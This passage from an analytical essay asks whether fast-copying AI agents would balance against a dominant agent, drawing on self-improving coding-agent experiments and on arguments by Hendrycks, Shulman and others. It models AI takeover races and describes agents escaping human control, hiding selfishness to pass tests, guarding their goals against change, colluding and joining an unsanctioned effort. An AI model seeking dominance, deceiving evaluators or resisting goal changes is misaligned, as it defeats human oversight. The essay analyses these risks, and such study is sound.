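However, 10,000 agents with the same weights and instructions are in some respects a single unit. They provide 10,000 observations of one practice but no comparison with another. If one company changes the instructions for all of them, any mistake reaches every agent at once. In the earlier calculations, large populations protected a good practice from bad luck because their units failed or succeeded separately.

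A practice can spread as text or code without anyone retraining a model. An agent that learns to run the tests before submitting its work can write this down for agents with quite different weights to read. In a state's army, an equivalent instruction might take years to pass from the staff college to the regiments.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent produce modified versions of itself and selected among them by testing them. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

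The system starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. At each step, a fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent takes a coding test and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The model's weights do not change, so only the tools and working methods evolve.

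The best of 80 new agents solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, while the original solved 20 percent. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a problem and then chose one of them. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It produced two agents at a time, so each took roughly eight hours and cost an average of $275. At that pace, the 59 generations that a practice with a 10 percent advantage needs would take about three weeks. The three-week estimate is only an illustration, because the experiment measured how far the best agent improved, not how a practice spread through a population.

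The archive matters for Waltz's argument because it makes elimination largely unnecessary. It keeps every version that still works, and even a poor one may become a parent later. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored below their parents, and it would have ended if the procedure had removed such versions. Zhang and colleagues got worse results in a comparison run that had no archive and always modified the latest working version. Storage is cheap enough that developers can keep poor versions, whereas a state's institutions are hard to restore after a neighbour has absorbed it.

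The improvements also helped agents running on other models, but by very different amounts. The evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 23 to 33 percent with OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 19 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So an agent can copy another's methods almost instantly and still gain little from them, much as Germany gained little from copying the British fleet.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learns only from its own line of descent. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents also learn from one another. It picks two parents at a time and gives each the other's code changes, failed attempts and test records before they produce offspring. After each system had produced the same number of new agents, the best agent from the sharing system solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for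 a version that kept the lines separate. The sharing system repaired faults in an agent's code in 1.4 rounds on average, while the separate version took 5.

The comparison between the two systems is informative because both used the same models on matching schedules. The rise from the original agent's 20 percent is harder to interpret because Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. Some of the gain probably came from the stronger model rather than from the agents' changes.

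Other successors alter more of the process:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants do, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools in the middle of a task, so a new practice need not wait for a new generation.
- Some systems can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as examples.
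- In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and the evaluators that score them evolve together, so the time formula, with its fixed advantage, fits this case poorly.

Reported scores have kept rising. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one system that solved 78.3 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks. But the systems behind these scores use different models and are sometimes tested on different tasks, so the scores don't measure how much faster selection has become.

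### Imitation among simulated users

In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes put language models' strategies through rounds of cultural evolution, in which later agents learn from successful earlier ones. According to Willis and colleagues, that work used small populations and two-player games, where reputations can support cooperation. Their own later study used 512 players who could not identify or communicate with one another.

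Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. Half of the requests were for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, producing 9,216 programs in all. Because the programs could play without further calls to a model, simulating hundreds of players took little compute.

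Each simulated user had a model and an attitude, selfish or collective, and played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation of games, users copied one another's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. The copier got another program written by the same model with the same attitude, not the successful program itself. Copying was therefore much less exact than it could be among software agents.

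Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the players' total payoff on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible result) to 100 percent (the best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
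| Contributing to a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough players contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that can run out | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In all three games, selfish users took over in large groups. In small groups, some collective users met mostly others like themselves and did well enough for users elsewhere to copy them. Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to this group selection.

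They also say their analysis describes where imitation leads, not how long a real population would take to get there. Their rules allow a rough estimate in generations. In the shared-fund game with groups of 64, a player who never contributes earns about 0.33 more than one who always does, on the scale from 0 to 1 used for copying. Under the Fermi rule, that gap gives a net pull of 0.16, so refusing to contribute would spread from 5 to 95 percent of users in about 36 generations. Real strategies differ less. In a test of four-player games, GPT's collective programs cooperated 67 percent of the time and its selfish ones 9 percent. That smaller difference would raise the estimate to about 60 generations.

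The estimate is sensitive to how strongly users respond to a payoff gap. When Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with selection four times as strong and then a quarter as strong, the always-and-never case took about 10 and 143 generations, respectively. A generation has no fixed length, so 36 generations would take three years if users reconsidered their assistant once a month, but a day and a half if software did it for them every hour.

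### Agreeing on a name

Agents can also become alike when no practice is better than another. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with 24 agents running on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider population.

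With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter by round 15, counting time in units that scale with the number of agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. In a simpler version with two letters, one model's agents kept their letter after a success 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a failure 97.3 percent of the time.

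If one letter went from a tenth of the choices to 95 percent in 15 rounds, its odds grew as though it had an average advantage of about 0.34 per round. But a letter gains an advantage only by becoming popular, so this rate measures how quickly agents conform, not how quickly they would find a practice that works. As an illustration, if each round required two model responses in sequence and each response took ten seconds, the 15 measured rounds would last five minutes.

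Ashery and colleagues then tested how hard it was to overturn a convention by adding more and more agents that always used the other letter, until the rest followed. This required between 2 and 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any pressure. The letters were equally useful, and agents with no memory had shown no significant preference between them, but repeated interaction favoured one. Fast agreement among copies of a model may therefore reflect a bias in that model that other models may not share.

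### What stays slow

A new practice that requires new weights needs a training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and gives a speculative figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. On a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, those runs would take about 40 hours and nearly five months, respectively. Developers also have to prepare the data and test the result. Zhang and colleagues thought that self-improving agents might eventually rewrite their own training programs, but left this for later work because training is expensive.

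Computing capacity also limits how many agents can run. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla find that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. When chips are scarce, a new copy has to displace something else, so somebody must choose which of the many possible agents to run.

Testing can cost more than copying. Weng and colleagues spent about $13,000 on a run, mostly on tests. A full run in *Evo-Harness* (2026), which studies agents that evolve their own skills, took two to eight hours with 16 parallel workers, and all the experiments together cost about $100,000. To save money, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) used only 60 tasks from each of two large tests. On 60 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such tasks would score below 44 or above 56 percent about a third of the time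 by chance.

Small advantages take many tests to detect. Suppose one agent solves 50 percent of tasks and another 55 percent. If they work on separate random samples, each needs about 800 tasks before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a selection procedure that uses 60 tasks will often keep the weaker agent, and exact copying then spreads that agent unchanged.

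Coding agents can be tested unusually quickly because a computer can run the finished program at once. If an agent manages a company's investments or its relations with suppliers, it may take a year to see that a decision was good. Running a thousand copies at different companies would make the average result less subject to luck, but the results would still take as long. A simulation could provide results sooner, though it would select agents that do well in the simulation.

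Faster copying also does not guarantee that a population settles on a rule. In the cycles Urbano Arellano and Wang describe, shorter rounds would only make each rule replace the last one sooner.

### Two observed rates

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its measure, which combines scores on many tests. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months. The lag may be longer in practice. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months.

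This four-month lag measures how long the first follower takes to match the leader's results, not how long a practice takes to spread through the whole industry. Followers train their own models, and they may copy published methods or discover others for themselves. The closest parallel among states is the time between Prussia's victory over France and the first good copy of the Prussian general staff, rather than the 35 years the staff system took to reach all the main powers.

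A practice can become common much faster among agents that are already running. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one unsanctioned effort, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

If we assume that such an effort started with a single agent and spread over three days, its odds would have to grow by about 11 percent an hour. A high share of participants is also weak evidence of imitation, because agents built on the same model may separately reach the same decision in the same situation. Nor does it show whether the agents that joined did better than those that stayed out, as selection would require.

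The table applies the time formula to rounds of different lengths. The middle column uses 13 rounds, the number imitation needs under the Fermi rule with the largest possible payoff gap. The last column uses 59 rounds, the number a practice with a 10 percent advantage needs. The times in both columns are illustrations, even where the round length was measured.

| Length of one round | Basis | 13 rounds | 59 rounds |
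|---|---|---|---|
| One minute: agents exchange instructions | Assumed | 13 minutes | 1 hour |
| 8.4 hours: an agent modifies its code and takes a test | Calculated from the Darwin Gödel Machine run | 4.6 days | 3 weeks |
| One month: users reconsider their assistants | Assumed | 13 months | 5 years |
| Four months: developers match a leading model | Epoch AI's measured lag, treated as a round | 4.3 years | 20 years |
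| One year: a decision shows its result | Assumed | 13 years | 59 years |

The first row applies only if a minute is long enough to tell which instructions work better. Agents could exchange advice about alliances that quickly, but they couldn't tell whether it worked until a dangerous rival appeared and an ally either helped or didn't.

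## Whether fast selection would make AI agents balance

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. If selection favoured balancing, balancing could then spread among agents long before anyone had finished studying them. But fast copying would also help an agent trying to dominate the others, because it could start more copies of itself and use their earnings to rent more chips.

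### A race between the leader and its rivals

Suppose one agent, or a group of agents acting together, controls 20 percent of the chips and money in a system. The ratio of its resources to everyone else's starts at 1:4 and grows by about 2 percent a day. To hold half of the total, the leader has to raise that ratio fourfold, to 1:1, which takes ln(4)/0.02, or about 69 days.

Once one agent was stronger than all the others combined, no coalition could outweigh it. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could band together against an agent that seeks power, but that this would be useless after that point.

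Suppose that agents with 5 percent of the resources outside the leader's control are ready to join a coalition against the leader, and that this readiness spreads among the rest. For the share to reach half, the ratio of resources held by ready agents to those held by the others has to rise from 1:19 to 1:1. The number of days this takes is 2.94 divided by the daily rate. All the rates in the table are assumptions.

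| Daily rate at which balancing spreads | Days until half of the others balance | Leader's share by then | When the balancers outweigh the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 31% | Day 27 to day 68 |
| 0.074 | 40 | 36% | Briefly, around day 53 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 45% | Never |
| 0.02 | 147 | 83% | Never |

In the third row, half of the other agents are balancing ten days before the leader reaches half of all resources. They still lose, because they hold only about 28 percent of resources against the leader's 45 percent, and the leader passes 50 percent before enough others join. With these starting shares, balancing has to spread nearly four times as fast as the leader grows to succeed.

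If copying makes both sides ten times faster, the leader needs about seven days to reach half and the practice in the first row needs about three. The practice still gets there first, but the balancers outweigh the leader for about four days instead of six weeks. If the coalition plans to cut off the leader's electricity and people need a week to arrange it, the plan works in the slow race but comes too late in the fast one.

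The leader and the balancers may not speed up equally. A practice written as text can reach another agent in seconds, while the leader needs chips, which take months to make. This helps the balancers, unless the leader can rent or steal existing chips. But the leader sees its profits every day, while the others may not learn whether joining a coalition benefits them until they have confronted the leader.

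Rivals could also slow the leader by copying whatever makes it grow faster. If they halved its growth advantage every 30 days, its share would level off at about 37 percent. If each halving took 60 days, its share would pass half on about day 140. To keep the leader below half, rivals would have to halve its advantage at least every 48 days. Such emulation is internal balancing, so free-riding is less of a problem. But it works only on advantages that rivals have the knowledge and resources to copy. An agent can read the leader's instructions and still lack its chip factory, just as Qin's rivals knew its methods but had lost the land and soldiers they needed to use them.

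### When thousands of copies are one unit

The leader in this race may consist of thousands of programs. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why copies of a program might act as one. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that models a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

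In his account, superorganisms would do well because they could delete their members freely. A group could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist both methods. Deletion would also keep the group's aims stable, since a copy that ran only briefly would have little time to develop new aims.

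Shulman expects emulations to multiply until their earnings barely cover the rent of the computers they run on. A lineage with a modest advantage can then eliminate all the others. If a computer rents for 10 a day and an ordinary emulation earns 10, a new lineage whose members earn 11 can offer 10.5 for the computer. An ordinary emulation that matches the offer loses 0.5 a day until it runs out of money. This is competition in Waltz's sense, and is much harsher than anything great powers usually face. It favours productivity and a willingness to be deleted, but an emulation gains nothing in this market by resisting a stronger rival.

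The free-rider problem disappears inside a superorganism, because copies with the same aims gain nothing by leaving the work to one another, but it remains between superorganisms, and there may be very few of them. Ten thousand agents in eight lineages of 1,250 would behave like eight units. Bad luck could then easily eliminate a useful practice that only one lineage had, and shorter rounds would bring the result sooner without changing the odds.

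Shulman also imagines two powers whose weapons are so destructive that a first strike would wipe out the victim, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who cared about their own lives would see this as a disaster. A superorganism might accept it, since it could build new hardware and replace the lost copies. Waltz credited nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace among great powers, and such deterrence would be weaker among these agents. A third power would make the attack less attractive, though. If three lineages start with 100 units of strength each, and one destroys another but loses 90 percent of its own strength, it has 10 units left and faces a rival with 100.

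Agents that share weights can have different aims, as when one bargains for a buyer against another that represents the seller. Shulman's argument depends on copies keeping the same motives and putting them ahead of their own survival. If agents simply follow instructions, the competing unit is more likely to be the user, company or government instructing them.

Superorganisms might also find a way out of anarchy. Shulman suggests that rival lineages could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. If the lineages regularly reset these teams to a saved state, no side would need to fear that the inspectors were collecting secrets for an attack. He thinks such arrangements could grow into a singleton, a form of global governance able to control evolutionary pressures. Waltz's theory, which assumes anarchy, would then no longer apply.

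### Whether anything would be left to select

Selection needs units that differ, and AI could make it possible to stop them from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. It would also allow institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

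Digital error correction is one reason to take this seriously. If each bit of an agent's 2.8-terabyte file had a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, a single copy would pick up about 22 million errors. If the agent's owner kept five copies in separate places and restored each bit to the majority value, an error would survive only when at least three copies failed at the same bit, and the expected number of errors would fall to about 0.0002. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but imperfect, and that it is unclear where the mutations in AI evolution would come from.

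An agent that wanted to keep its goals could protect them from change, much as error correction protects its files. It would refuse changes to its goals and test whether its successors had the same ones.

Even if copying were perfect, the existing differences between lineages would remain, and the fastest-growing lineage would continue to outgrow the rest. But if no lineage balanced when copying became exact, selection could not create the practice. Agents could still start balancing without selection, because an agent with fixed goals can change its methods. An agent that had wanted the same thing for a century could work out that joining a coalition against a threatening rival served its goals.

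Variation could resume in several ways. A disaster could destroy too many stored copies, or members of a lineage could disagree about how an old goal applied to a new situation. Agents could also change themselves deliberately. Shulman warns that competition could force emulations to adopt alterations that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or changed values, because a lineage that refused might no longer earn enough to keep running.

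This last possibility limits how much lock-in can support a balance of power. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lasting stability is feasible, but it may not be for lineages that have to compete. Eight lineages bidding for the same chips may have to accept a risky improvement that a single dominant institution could turn down. Goals are therefore most likely to become fixed after one lineage, or an agreement among several, has ended the competition.

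### Selfish agents and domesticated agents

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about what selection among AI systems would favour before then. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: members of a population must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He thinks AI development meets all three, and that competition between companies and between countries will make selection intense.

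He expects the result to be selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will tend to do better, so other companies copy it. Companies also stop checking their agents' work once it has gone well for a while, because checking costs money.

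If Hendrycks is right, selection would give agents the drive to preserve themselves that Waltz's theory requires, but not necessarily a habit of joining coalitions. In the six-state example, the selfish agents he describes would be among the abstainers.

Hendrycks nevertheless hopes for a coalition of AI systems, which he calls an AI Leviathan after Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign power. His model is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of how humans banded together against domineering individuals, helped by weapons that let a weak person kill a strong one. He recommends that people help AI systems form this coalition and prepare the technical infrastructure early, but he does not predict that selection will produce it. He also worries that power among AI systems may be too concentrated for it to work. If the Leviathan gained a monopoly of force, the agents would no longer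 be in anarchy.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. In their view, selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors. People choose which AI systems to develop and release, so the process is closer to breeding dogs. Many breeds are meek because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality, as some breeders select dogs for fighting.

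Boudry and Friederich also deny that commercial competition must make a technology more dangerous. They point out that airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that its designers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

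On this view, today's agents would hardly count as Waltz's units. If an assistant began to resist another company's agents without instructions, its developer would probably treat this as a fault and withdraw it. The companies and governments that own the agents would do any balancing, at the speed they make decisions. An agent that a government built to use against a stronger rival would be part of a balance of power in the same way a warship is.

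This argument depends on how well the breeders can see what they are selecting. An agent that understood its tests could behave well until it had passed them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with a motive to deceive its developers must already be somewhat selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer about origins, but training might still produce a little selfishness by accident, and testing might then favour the agents that hid it best.

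Both sides agree that if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek survival and dominance. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral, like domestic animals that have begun to breed on their own. Feral agents would also resemble Waltz's states more closely than other AI agents would. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that highly intelligent agents would leave their development to blind selection when they could plan it. They add that natural selection has less effect when improvements pass freely between lineages. Socialization would then matter more than competition, and the practices that spread would depend on which agents the others regarded as successful.

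In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still describes Darwinian selection as a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in nature. He is more sceptical of instrumental convergence, the argument that an intelligent agent will try to survive because survival helps with almost any goal. He writes that this argument rests on contested assumptions, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he calls it weak and speculative. If the argument is correct, though, agents could meet Waltz's survival condition without having undergone selection.

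*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists selection pressures among seven factors that could contribute to miscoordination, conflict or collusion between AI agents. To form a coalition against a dominant agent, agents need much the same abilities as they would need to collude against the people in charge, including the ability to find partners and keep promises to them. Developers who select against collusion may therefore also select against balancing.

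### Balancing without selection

The best argument for expecting AI agents to balance is that they could learn to from human history. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and accounts of the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon are easy to find. An agent could therefore know, without having seen another agent destroyed, what may happen when a rival grows unopposed. It could also work this out by reasoning.

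Prior knowledge would change the starting point of the race against the leader. If half of the other agents were ready to join a coalition on the first day, they would hold 40 percent of all resources against the leader's 20 percent. They would hold more than the leader for the first 35 days even if nobody else joined.

AI agents would still have to overcome the free-rider problem. Willis and colleagues used several games, including one in which players can prevent a disaster, which is structured much like the six-state example. A player who does not contribute keeps 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes. Contributing therefore raises a player's expected payoff in a single round only if that player has more than a 50 percent chance of being decisive. If the others contribute independently and with equal probability, that chance is never more than 44 percent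 in a group of four, or about 10 percent in a group of 64.

The players in that study saw only how many had contributed in the previous round, so their failure to cooperate in large groups is weak evidence that agents able to identify one another and negotiate would also fail.

Agents might be better than governments at forming coalitions. Willis and colleagues note that developers can read a fixed strategy before they use it, and agents might be able to read one another's strategies too. A government that signs a treaty has no comparable way to inspect its ally's intentions. Suppose three agents each run a program that joins the coalition only if the other two run the same program. None of them can free-ride on the others, because each knows the coalition won't form without it. The agents would need a reliable way to confirm that the code they had read was the code actually running.

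Copies of one model might not need to negotiate. If all six units in the example reason identically, each can infer that the others will decide as it does. The choice is then between all six joining, which gives each of them 20, and none joining, which gives them nothing. However, the copies would also make the same mistakes, so if the model underestimates the rival, no copy will warn the others.

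Historical examples do not consistently favor balancing either. An agent that had read about Napoleon's wars would know that Bavaria gained from joining him, and that the Dutch Republic had earlier ruined its finances by resisting Louis XIV. It might decide to stay out, or to side with the leading agent early. Defeat may also harm an agent less than it harms a state. An agent has little reason to fight if the winner is likely to keep a stored copy of it, or if it does not mind being switched off.

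If agents did form a coalition for these reasons, they would be using foresight. Speed would help them calculate, negotiate and check one another's promises before the leader grew too strong, but no agent would have to fail first or copy a survivor.
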